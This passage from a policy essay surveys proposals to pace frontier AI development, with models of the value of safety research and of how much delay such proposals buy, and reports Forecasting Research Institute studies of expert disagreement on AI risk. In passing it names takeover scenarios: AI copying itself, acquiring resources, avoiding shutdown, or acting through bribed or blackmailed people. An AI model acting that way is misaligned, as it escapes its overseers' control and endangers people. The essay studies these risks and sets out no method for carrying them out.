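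The choice between pacing, a halt and a ban therefore depends largely on how hard people think the safety problem is. Amodei hopes for major progress in a year or two. The AI Futures Project thinks getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown. Yampolskiy thinks no amount of time would be enough.

### How much time the proposals would buy

Anthropic has already slowed down slightly on its own, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make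 up a finished model, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Lifland estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, so most progress doesn't have to wait for the training run. The delay is more useful for its stated purpose, since it gives the people securing the weights six more weeks.

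Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research, and Amodei suggests that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Lifland, Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the effect of such waits. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates the effect of a cap on capability research.

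| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for capability research | 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 37 days for superintelligence |
| Waiting 60 days | 126 days for superintelligence |
| Waiting 60–90 days | 2 months for full automation of AI research, 3.5–5 months for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
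| Limiting capability research to 15% of computing power | About a year for the "intelligence explosion" |

The waits have a limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Only the cap comes close to the year or two that Amodei wants. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's first essay to advising a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon to slow from 90 km/h to 50, when the driver should stop. After reading about the 14 days, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have said 85 km/h instead of 50.

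The AI Futures Project's proposals go further. In August 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out four options for the United States:

- A temporary pause. The government could enforce this by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers.
- Minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research. Only 5 percent would be left for everything else.
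- A rule that companies may use only older models for AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- A limit on risk, which independent assessors would enforce. For example, each company might have to keep its existential risk below 1 percent a month.

Lifland and colleagues thought the limit on risk would be ideal if governments could run it well, but it is also the hardest option to carry out. Their example of a 1 percent monthly limit would still let a single company run a risk of about 11 percent over a year, and each additional company would add to the total. Companies could get around the minimum shares, as they could the one-third target for research budgets, by passing off capability research as safety research. To discourage this, Lifland and colleagues would make companies publish nearly all the code and results from their safety computing, which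 would let rivals copy anything useful.

The 15 percent cap is the project's more recent proposal, from November. Companies would report how they use their computing power, and independent auditors would check the reports. In Larsen and Dean's example of such a report, capability research gets 64 percent, customers 19 percent and other research 4 percent. They think a year's delay would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use the year to put a more durable policy in place. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every form of pacing needs audited reports, because companies could otherwise break the rules on unmonitored computers.

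### Who should pay for extra safety work

A company that gives safety research more computing power has to take it from something else. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether it should come from capability research, which slows development, or from customers, which doesn't. Gan's model, like Jones's spending model, includes a tradeoff between safety and other things people value, but in Gan's model people give up AI services instead of consumption in general.

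The model has one AI company, which starts by using 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to go from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. Its computing power doubles every six months, and better AI models do research faster. If the company halved the share of computing power for capability research, that research would run at about 71 percent of its normal speed at any given point. Because computing power keeps growing, the company would finish only 4.1 months late.

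Gan calculates the risk of catastrophe in each month as

(*h* + *k* × speed) × *e*^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the *state risk*, which people face every month they use AI at a given level of capability, because the system has repeated opportunities to do harm. *k* is the *step risk*, which comes with each gain in capability, because training a more capable system is dangerous however long it takes. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both risks in the same proportion.

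If the company takes two months instead of one to pass through some level of capability, the state risk at that level doubles and the step risk stays the same. But researchers know more by the time the company reaches later levels, which makes those levels safer. Slowing down lowers the total risk only if the extra knowledge reduces risk by more than the longer exposure adds. With Gan's baseline values, the reduction from a small slowdown is over five times as large as the addition. If safety research were only a tenth as productive, the same slowdown would make a catastrophe more likely. The two effects cancel out at about 16 percent of the baseline productivity.

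Gan then looks for the best plan that deprives customers of no more than 11.5 percent of the services they would receive during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. In this plan, the company moves computing power from customers to safety research early, when models are less useful to customers and new safety knowledge protects against nearly all the danger still to come. Safety research's share starts at more than a third and is back to 5 percent halfway through the growth in capability. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if Gan assumes a lower risk at the start.

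Gan adds up the monthly risks to get a cumulative hazard *H*, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*). Both results come from the plan cutting *H* by about 49 percent, from 1.39 to 0.71 in the high-risk case and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the low-risk case.

The results also depend on assumed risks. Gan takes the 75 percent risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and sets the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause at the start would cut it to 40 percent. Because the model assumes that more time makes AI much safer, it can't be evidence that this is true. A simpler plan that keeps safety research at 14.5 percent throughout lowers the risk from 75 to 58 percent in the baseline. If safety research is a quarter as productive and the underlying dangers are the same, that plan lowers the risk only from 97.9 to 96.8 percent.

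The fall from 75 to 51 percent involves no slowdown. Every new capability arrives on its original date, and only customers give anything up. Gan's results for the high-risk case show that slowing becomes important when customers can give up more. The brackets show the longest delay to any capability.

| Services customers may lose | Risk with no slowdown | Risk with slowdown, if customers can use the freed computing power | Risk with slowdown, if they can't |
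|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% (almost none) | 50.1% (0.5 months) |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% (1.0 months) | 28.2% (2.3 months) |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% (2.8 months) | 14.5% (5.1 months) |

The last two columns differ because capability research frees a lot of computing power when it ends. If customers can use that power at once, they gain a lot from an early finish, so they lose less by giving up computing power beforehand than by waiting longer. If they can't use it, they lose little from a delay, and capability research should give up computing power too. In the baseline, the better choice changes when customers can use about 64 percent of all computing power after the finish.

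Where the computing power for extra safety work should come from also depends on how much a company already uses for capability research, because each percentage point taken from a larger share causes less delay. If capability research gets more than 64 percent, the extra computing power should come from that share, no matter how much customers could use. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its computing costs in the first half of 2026 went to things other than paying customers, so Gan concludes that extra safety work should come from slowing capability research. However, the 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could be below 64 percent.

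The model leaves out one of the main reasons people want to slow down, which is to give governments and the public time to react. It treats a gain in capability as equally dangerous whether it takes a week or a year, except that a faster gain leaves researchers less time to learn. Oddly, an early pause can therefore lower the risk in the model even if nobody learns anything, because computing power builds up during the pause and the company then rushes through the most dangerous levels. Goertzel opposed a pause because he feared such a rush.

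### Whether rivals would overtake

Gan's company has no real competitors, so a rule that no capability may arrive more than 12 months late takes their place. In reality, a company or country that slows down may lose its lead to someone less careful. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the year or two he wants could use up the whole lead. His answer, as Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down.

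Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the American lead is larger than it looks, because the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. As AI takes over more research, computing power increasingly determines how many researchers a country has. By a rough calculation, if American companies used 15 percent of their computing power for capability research and Chinese companies used 64 percent, the Americans would still have about twice as much for that research. But several American companies would be competing with one another. If four of them split the American total equally and China pooled its share in one project, each American company would have only about half as much as the Chinese project.

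According to Lifland and colleagues, slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. The effect would be largest if copying is the main reason China is so close behind. Slowing down alone could gain some time, but Lifland thinks a slowdown of many years requires an agreement with China.

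### Longer exposure and delayed benefits

Slowing down can also prolong other dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that halting development isn't safe if risky technologies already exist. Faster development may bring solutions sooner, and richer societies are willing to pay more for safety. They find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a similar argument, that growth may raise the risk in each year but leave fewer dangerous years overall.

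This is a good argument against slowing all technology, but pacing slows only AI. In an earlier version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) describe the acceleration they have in mind as "sector-neutral", meaning it affects every field alike. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) recommends delaying dangerous technologies while speeding up those that reduce risk, an idea Bostrom calls differential technological development. Society could slow AI and still develop vaccines as fast as possible.

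The remaining drawback of delay depends on how much AI would reduce other dangers. Shulman and Thornley's risk figures for engineered pandemics and nuclear war add up to about 0.08 percent a year. Even if advanced AI would immediately end both dangers, delaying it by ten years would add only about 0.8 percentage points of risk. Their figure for AI is 10 percent, so the delay would be worthwhile if it removed more than about a twelfth of that risk. It would have to remove more if synthetic biology soon let almost anyone cause a catastrophe.

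Delaying AI would also let people die whom it could have saved. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only people who are alive now and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. If superintelligence let people keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, the average person could expect to live roughly another 1,400 years instead of 40. Developing it would then raise life expectancy even if it had a 97 percent chance of killing everyone immediately.

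Bostrom thinks some delay can be worthwhile, because waiting may make superintelligence safer. About 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year. For people who expect to live for many centuries after superintelligence, a year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Gan assumes that a one-year pause would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent, which is far more than enough. A 40-year ban would have to lower the risk by up to 26 points, which is impossible if the risk starts at 10 percent. People who also care about future generations, or who doubt that AI would extend lives so much, should accept longer delays.

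People can still benefit from existing AI while development slows. Larsen and Dean would move much of the computing power used for capability research to serving customers. In one of their examples, customers' share of computing power rises from 19 to 51 percent. Doctors and scientists would wait longer for better models but could use current ones more.

If a slowdown has to be short, its timing matters. Bostrom often favours moving quickly to highly capable AI, then pausing briefly before fully deploying it. Any slowdown justified by Gan's model comes mostly at the start, while state risk is low. However, the model's baseline assumes that a month of safety work is equally productive at every capability level. Amodei's comparison with bacteria suggests that researchers learn more from more capable systems, which would favour a later slowdown.

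## How different beliefs produce different recommendations

One short calculation produces most of the positions described so far, depending on the numbers people put into it. The value of a research programme is

*value* = *P* × *r* × *S*

Here *P* is the probability of an existential catastrophe without the programme. It already accounts for the safety work that companies will do anyway because customers want products that behave well. The share of this risk that the programme removes is *r*, which measures tractability. It depends on the programme's size, since $100 billion should remove more risk than $1 billion. *S* is the value at stake, which the examples below set at $3,400 trillion (340 million Americans at $10 million each).

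The result is the most that anyone should pay for the programme. It isn't a recommended budget, because a cheaper programme might do nearly as well.

### Two forecasts worked through

The risk figures in this table come from two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Experts worried about AI forecast a 20 percent risk, and a sceptical group forecast 0.12 percent. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts.

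| Risk by 2100 | Share the programme removes | Value | Value per year over 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | One tenth | $68 trillion | $907 billion |
| 0.12% | One tenth | $408 billion | $5.4 billion |
| 0.12% | One ten-thousandth | $408 million | $5.4 million |

The first row would justify spending about 3 percent of American GDP every year. The second would justify more than four times the roughly $1.2 billion that funders outside the AI companies are committing in 2026, even though it uses the sceptics' forecast. The third would justify little more than Hanson's dozen people keeping watch.

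The sceptics' forecast is about 170 times lower than the worried experts', but it could still justify a sizeable programme. To value the programme at only a few million dollars a year, someone must also believe that it would achieve almost nothing.

Jones's baseline supports the same conclusion. Spending a whole year's GDP, about $31 trillion, lowers the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point, a reduction worth $8.5 trillion by the formula used here. With the same 1 percent risk, that reduction would be well worth buying if it cost $1 trillion.

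These figures are rough, and the errors don't all run in one direction:

- The forecasts are for the whole world, and some Americans might survive a collapse of civilisation.
- By 2100, most Americans alive today will have died of something else. A catastrophe late in the century would therefore kill far fewer of them than the calculation assumes.
- Nothing is discounted. Shulman and Thornley note that American regulators analyse policies at rates of 3 and 7 percent a year. If the catastrophe would come in 50 years, the $408 billion in the second row shrinks to $93 billion at 3 percent and $14 billion at 7 percent. At the higher rate, it would only just cover a programme costing $1 billion a year.
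- The calculation leaves out everyone in other countries and everyone not yet born. Counting the rest of the world at the American value would multiply the results by about 24.

A fuller account of the stakes can also make them larger. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) estimates that people would pay 70 percent or more of their consumption every year to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction when the alternative is lasting prosperity thanks to AI. However, this estimate assumes the risk is removed with certainty, which no research programme can guarantee.

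### Spending now or later

A programme can be worth its cost and still be a worse choice than waiting. Comparing the two requires a timing factor, *t*, and a probability, *q*. The timing factor is the amount the money would achieve if people invested it and spent it later, divided by the amount it would achieve now. It combines interest with whatever researchers learn in the meantime. The probability *q* is the chance that there will still be time to use the money. Waiting is better if *t* × *q* is more than 1.

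Hanson argued in 2019, in effect, that *t* is very large. A century of interest alone would make it about 130, so waiting would be right even with a 90 percent chance of being too late.

With five years to go, interest adds only 28 percent. But if researchers will also be twice as productive by then, because they will have better systems to study, *t* is about 2.6, and waiting is still better as long as the chance of having time exceeds 39 percent. So a short timeline doesn't by itself settle whether to wait. Amodei's comparison of early models to bacteria implies that *t* was large in 2023, and his case for acting now depends on *t* having fallen since.

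The formula assumes that funders can move money freely between years. But training researchers takes time, so a funder who waits for the ideal moment may find nobody to hire.

Uncertainty about when dangerous AI will arrive also gives extra weight to early arrival. According to a 2015 technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, people will have done less work on the problem if they need the solution sooner. Because returns to research diminish, an extra unit of work is then worth more. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that dangerous AI arrives early, after 10 units of safety work, and a 90 percent chance that it arrives late, after 100. If the value of one more unit is inversely proportional to the total, the early scenario accounts for just over half the value of that unit. Someone who thinks early arrival is unlikely can therefore still want much of today's research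 to prepare for it.

This works only if researchers can do something useful in the early scenario. If nobody can make progress until the dangerous systems exist, an early deadline makes the work more urgent but no more effective.

### How difficulty changes the case

Nobody knows how much work it would take to prevent misalignment, even to the nearest factor of ten. Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a way to reason about such cases in Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. Assume that a problem stays unsolved until total effort reaches some threshold. The threshold lies somewhere between a low figure *x* and a high figure *y*, and every doubling within that range is equally likely to contain it. The chance of success by the time effort reaches *z* is then

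ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*)

If *y* is a thousand times *x*, each doubling of effort between *x* and *y* adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success.

Suppose companies and existing funders will put in 100 units of effort before dangerous AI arrives, and a research programme would raise the total to 200. Suppose also that if the problem is still unsolved by then, the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent.

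| Effort the problem needs | Risk without the programme | Risk with the programme | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 100 units | 0% | 0% | No risk to remove |
| 1 to 1,000 units | 10% | 7% | 30% |
| 10 to 10,000 units | 20% | 17% | 15% |
| 1,000 to 1,000,000 units | 30% | 30% | 0% |

If the problem is easy, companies solve it without the programme, which is then a waste. If it is somewhat harder, the programme has value. From the second row to the third, the risk doubles but the share the programme removes halves, so its value is the same in both. In the last row, the risk is highest, but the programme is worthless because 200 units is far from enough. With a smoother spread of beliefs, the value would rise and fall gradually.

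People who believe the first row of the table and people who believe the last row reject the same programme for opposite reasons, and only the second group has good reason to look for an alternative. They could support a ban, as Yampolskiy's argument implies, a slowdown long enough for much more work to accumulate, or a far larger programme. Raising effort a thousandfold, to 100,000 units, would solve even the hardest version of the problem two times in three.

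Within the range where success is possible, disagreement about difficulty matters surprisingly little. Cotton-Barratt writes the value of an extra unit of research as *kB*/*z*, where *B* is the benefit of a solution, *z* is the effort so far and *k* is tractability. In his model,

*k* = *p* / ln(*y*/*z*)

where *p* is the chance that people solve the problem before effort reaches *y*. For a given *p*, someone who thinks the solution could take up to a million times the effort so far gets a *k* only three times smaller than someone who thinks it could take up to a hundred times. Thomas Kwa reaches a similar conclusion in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*.

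The second and third rows of the earlier table, by contrast, differ a thousandfold in how much risk the programme removes. Cotton-Barratt gives two reasons that would justify so large a gap between two programmes of the same size. The problem may be impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine, or clearly out of reach for now, like sending people to other stars. It isn't enough that the problem looks very hard. Hanson thought in 2019 that most safety work was still out of reach, and the model can't be used to refute this view because it assumes success is already possible.

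A single best guess about difficulty can also mislead. In *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, Fin Moorhouse (posting as finm, 2024) warns people who think the world will narrowly fail to solve a problem that their extra effort may well not change the outcome. In the example above, someone whose best guess is 150 units would expect the programme to solve the problem, since it raises effort from 100 units to 200. But if that guess could be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction, the programme has only about a one in ten chance of making the difference. Cotton-Barratt replied that a best guess can also make the programme look less useful than it is. Someone whose best guess is 1,000 units would expect the programme to make no difference, although with similar uncertainty it also has about a one in ten chance of doing so.

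### When the factors are linked

The calculation goes wrong if someone averages each factor separately when the factors depend on each other. In finm's example, a closed box is equally likely to contain a nearly impossible puzzle with a $1,000 prize or a trivial one with a $1 prize. The average prize is about $500 and the average chance of success is about a half, so multiplying them gives $250 for an hour's work. The true value is less than $1, because the $1,000 prize comes only with the nearly impossible puzzle.

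AI risk could have the same structure. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In one, advanced AI is uncontrollable, the risk is 40 percent and research removes none of it. In the other, AI is easy to control, the risk is 0.2 percent and research removes half of it. The average risk is about 20 percent and the average share removed is 25 percent, so multiplying these averages gives a reduction of about 5 percentage points. The correct figure is 0.05 points, a hundred times less. Even that reduction is worth $1.7 trillion, so the research would still pay, but on a far smaller scale than the averages imply.

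There is good reason to distrust anyone who quotes a frightening probability from one source and an encouraging success rate from another, because the probability may come mostly from cases in which the success rate doesn't apply. The link between risk and success rate can also strengthen the case for research, if the highest risk comes from problems that researchers could fix but companies would ignore.

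### The same risk with different policies

People who agree on the probability of doom can still recommend different policies. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol all put it at 5 percent. Alice thinks doubling safety research would remove a tenth of the risk, so she values such a programme at $17 trillion. Bob thinks researchers are studying the wrong kind of system, and that doubling their work would remove only one ten-thousandth of the risk. He values the programme at $17 billion, or about $230 million a year, which is less than Coefficient Giving alone committed in 2025. Carol thinks nobody can control a superintelligence, so she gives the research no value and wants a ban.

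People with very different estimates of the risk can also agree on policy. A programme that costs $1 billion a year for 75 years and removes a tenth of the risk is worth its undiscounted cost whether the risk is 20 percent or 0.12 percent, and stops being worthwhile only if the risk is below about 1 in 4,500. One sceptic quoted by the Forecasting Research Institute wanted the same policy response to a 1 percent chance that most of humanity dies as to a 25 percent chance, because both forecasts "easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'".

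That is right about cheap measures but not about expensive ones. Suppose a ten-year slowdown would cost 1 percent of GDP a year, about $3.1 trillion in all, and remove half the risk. If the risk were 20 percent, the slowdown would be worth $340 trillion, about a hundred times its cost, but if the risk were 0.12 percent, it would be worth only $2 trillion, which is less than its cost. A low estimate of the risk is therefore a much better argument against a long slowdown than against research. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, for instance, wants an international agreement to spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Someone who believed the sceptics' forecast would find it hard to support such a plan unless it had other benefits, such as giving workers more time to adjust.

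The *AI 2027* forecasters and their "normal technology" opponents also agree on some cheap measures in their joint essay for Asterisk. Both groups want AI companies to be more open about their systems, independent auditors to check them, and governments to get better at tracking progress. Neither wants AI systems to improve themselves without monitoring. These measures would help in a wide range of futures and cost little compared with several percent of GDP.

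Some people reject every version of the calculation, either because they distrust the risk estimates, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, or because they don't think governments should base policy on a tiny probability of an enormous loss. Showing them that 0.12 percent still justifies $5.4 billion a year won't change their minds.

### Beliefs and recommendations

The table below gives the answers that usually go with each position. Few people fit a row exactly, and many hold two positions at once, such as wanting both resilience and more research.

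| Position | How likely is catastrophe? | When could it come? | How hard is misalignment to fix? | Is early work useful? | Will society respond in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special effort yet | Low for now | Far off, after gradual progress | Nobody can tell before the systems exist | Very little; the same money will do far more later | Yes, once real faults appear |
| No special effort at all | Negligible | Makes no difference | Easy; ordinary engineering will fix it | Unnecessary | Yes; people will fix or switch off bad systems |
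| Ordinary policy and resilience | Too uncertain to put a number on | Over decades, if at all | Manageable with limits on access and good monitoring | Yes, especially on defences outside the AI model | Yes, if governments invest in preparation |
| Large research spending | 1 percent or more | Within 10 to 20 years | Hard, but money can buy progress | Yes | Not without public money, because companies are racing |
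| Pacing | Substantial | Within a few years | Soluble with a year or two of extra time | Yes, now that researchers have realistic systems to study | Only if companies and governments coordinate |
| A long halt or a ban | High | Within a few years, or whenever someone builds superintelligence | Many years of work, or impossible | Not enough while development continues | No, unless countries agree to stop |

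## What studies of the disagreement have found

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk and asked them to work out why. Eight weeks later, the two sides could summarise each other's arguments well but had barely changed their minds. Other researchers have since looked for the sources of the disagreement in podcast interviews, in a survey of AI experts and in economic forecasts.

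### Eight weeks of argument

The project followed a larger forecasting tournament in 2022, in which the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Neither group persuaded the other. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never understood the arguments, and others suspected that the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them.

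The institute tested both suspicions in a study reported by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction below 1 percent in the tournament. It also recruited eleven "concerned" participants, whom it expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10 percent. The concerned participants were safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well. Many were recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving).

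In this method, known as adversarial collaboration, opponents work together, show that they can state each other's views fairly, and try to agree on what evidence would change their minds. The sceptics read introductory material on AI risk and put questions to experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

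| Group | Median risk by 2100, at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

These figures are for human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but little of this change was due to the sceptics. Three of the six said they had become more hopeful because governments and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

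The gap is this large partly because the institute chose these people for their disagreement, so the medians of 0.12 and 20 percent don't represent superforecasters and AI experts in general. In the much broader tournament sample, the two groups' estimates of extinction differed by a factor of about eight rather than 170. Individual forecasts also varied widely around the medians. By the end, the most worried sceptic and the least worried member of the concerned group nearly agreed, while the sceptics' highest forecast was 20,000 times their lowest.

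Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) later published the study in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. Beliefs have also failed to shift in some adversarial collaborations on other topics. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had taken part in such projects reported that beliefs had shifted, 24 percent that they hadn't, and 41 percent that it was complicated.

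### What would change their minds

The participants and the institute's staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them questions whose answers would be known by 2030. The participants made quick forecasts on 33 of these and spent about an hour each on four. For each question, they estimated how likely the event was and what the risk of catastrophe would be if the event happened and if it didn't.

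One of the best questions was about METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Will METR or a similar organisation conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory? Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the answer would close about 5 percent of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. They illustrate this with two people they call Blake and Yael:

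- Blake puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.2 percent and Yael puts it at 22.9 percent, so they are 22.7 points apart.
- Blake gives a 15 percent chance that METR reports these abilities, and Yael gives 31.5 percent. The calculation uses a compromise of about 22 percent.
- If METR does report them, Yael's estimate rises to 30.5 percent and Blake's hardly moves, which leaves them about 30 points apart.
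- If METR doesn't, Yael's estimate falls to 19.4 percent, which leaves them about 19 points apart.

When these two gaps are weighted by how likely they are, the expected gap is about one point smaller than before.

So a report of dangerous abilities would move Blake and Yael further apart. They expect to converge only because the report probably won't come, in which case Yael will become a little less worried. Some sceptics would react more strongly than Blake. The median sceptic would go from 0.1 to 1 percent if METR reported these abilities, but that would still leave a very large gap, so one alarming test result probably wouldn't settle the argument.

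Some popular topics mattered even less. For example, learning how fast the economy grows in the short term would close less than 0.1% of the gap.

However, people may not know how they would react. The concerned participants generally said that new AI policies wouldn't change their forecasts much, yet several lowered their forecasts during the project because of policy news. Their answers also changed on a question about whether AI would kill large and increasing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. In the ten-minute version this was one of their biggest reasons for alarm, but after an hour's thought the median participant treated it as a reason to worry less. The 5 percent figure is therefore a rough estimate. It also applies to one question at a time, and nobody knows how much of the gap the answers to several questions would close together.

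### Where the two groups part

The sceptics did not doubt that powerful AI was coming. They gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at mental work in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields, and the concerned group gave 88 percent. The groups disagreed about what would happen after that. Rosenberg and colleagues identify four main sources of disagreement:

- **How long AI will take to get far beyond humans in every relevant field.** The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045. The median sceptic expected it by 2450.
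- **How often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction.** Sceptics argued that very few of the possible goals require getting rid of people. The concerned group replied that people use resources, and could get in the way, whatever an AI's goal is.
- **Whether killing everyone will remain difficult.** Some sceptics thought an AI would need strong physical abilities as well as mental ones. Others expected it to act through computer systems, or through people it had bribed or blackmailed.
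- **How well society will respond.** Sceptics expected people to react as the harm grew.

The groups' estimates were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and included less extreme outcomes, such as AI halving the population or making people's lives miserable. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance of at least one such outcome, and the concerned group gave 40 percent.

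This result is hard to interpret because the question changed both the period and the harm. The institute also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the medians were 1 percent and 32 percent. The groups therefore remain far apart even when the question includes disasters that leave many survivors. The longer period in the earlier question probably matters a great deal, but that question also asked about widespread misery, a much milder outcome than mass death.

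A 30 percent risk spread evenly over a thousand years is about 3.5 percent a century. Hanson's advice to wait makes much more sense for a risk like that than for one concentrated in the next few decades.

Several sceptics objected to being seen as unconcerned. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one wrote. The sceptic who wanted the same policy response to a 1 percent and a 25 percent chance was talking about the death of 60 percent of humanity, not extinction. For that person, the disagreement the group spent eight weeks discussing made no difference to policy. The study focused on forecasts, so it can't show how many of the other sceptics agreed.

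The groups also started from different assumptions. Both accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI will destroy a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years or that this species will survive alongside something smarter. One concerned participant observed that sceptics list the steps that lead to extinction and multiply their probabilities, while concerned people do the same with the steps that lead to survival. With five steps at 50 percent each, the sceptics' method gives a 3 percent chance of extinction and the concerned group's gives 97 percent. Neither calculation is useful until someone shows that its list contains the right steps.

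### Who has forecast better so far

If one side has been more accurate, that might be a reason to trust its view of the long run. The institute tried this with the 2022 tournament, in which 169 people took part. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, which it reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. On average, the superforecasters had given a 9.7 percent chance to the results AI achieved on four benchmarks, while the experts had given 24.6 percent. For example, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent.

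Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy and their estimates of existential risk.

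The zero correlation doesn't rule out that people who were right about AI in particular have different views of AI risk from those who were wrong, because many of the questions were about energy, weapons and other subjects. The check also can't compare the two groups from 2023 directly, because all the sceptics had taken part in the tournament but the institute recruited the concerned group separately.

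The superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress in the past, which is a good reason to distrust the sceptics' slow timelines. They gave a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while the experts gave 9 percent. The superforecasters' figure may well be too low. But being wrong about the speed of AI progress doesn't make someone wrong about whether AI systems will develop dangerous goals, or about how hard it is to kill everyone.

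### Facts, forecasts and values

Evidence can eventually settle a disagreement about facts or forecasts, but people with different values may never agree. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to measure how much of the dispute is about values. They used language models to analyse 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026.

The models extracted the guests' arguments about AI and split them into five kinds of claim: current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions and values. They also added unstated claims that the arguments needed. Koçak and colleagues then had the models compare every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one, excluding pairs from the same guest, which left 9,182 pairs. For each conflicting pair, the models looked for the points of disagreement and separated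 the "roots" from those that would disappear if the two guests settled a root.

The comparison of Yann LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy illustrates this. LeCun expects people to have AI assistants at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and he thinks these assistants will block manipulation the way spam filters block junk mail. He adds that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies, and that breakthroughs in AI will spread too quickly to give anyone a lasting advantage. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He says it would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a single bug, even as the system modified itself, and that an existential risk allows no second chance.

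The models found seven disagreements between them, of which three were roots:

- Will AI improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up? (A forecast)
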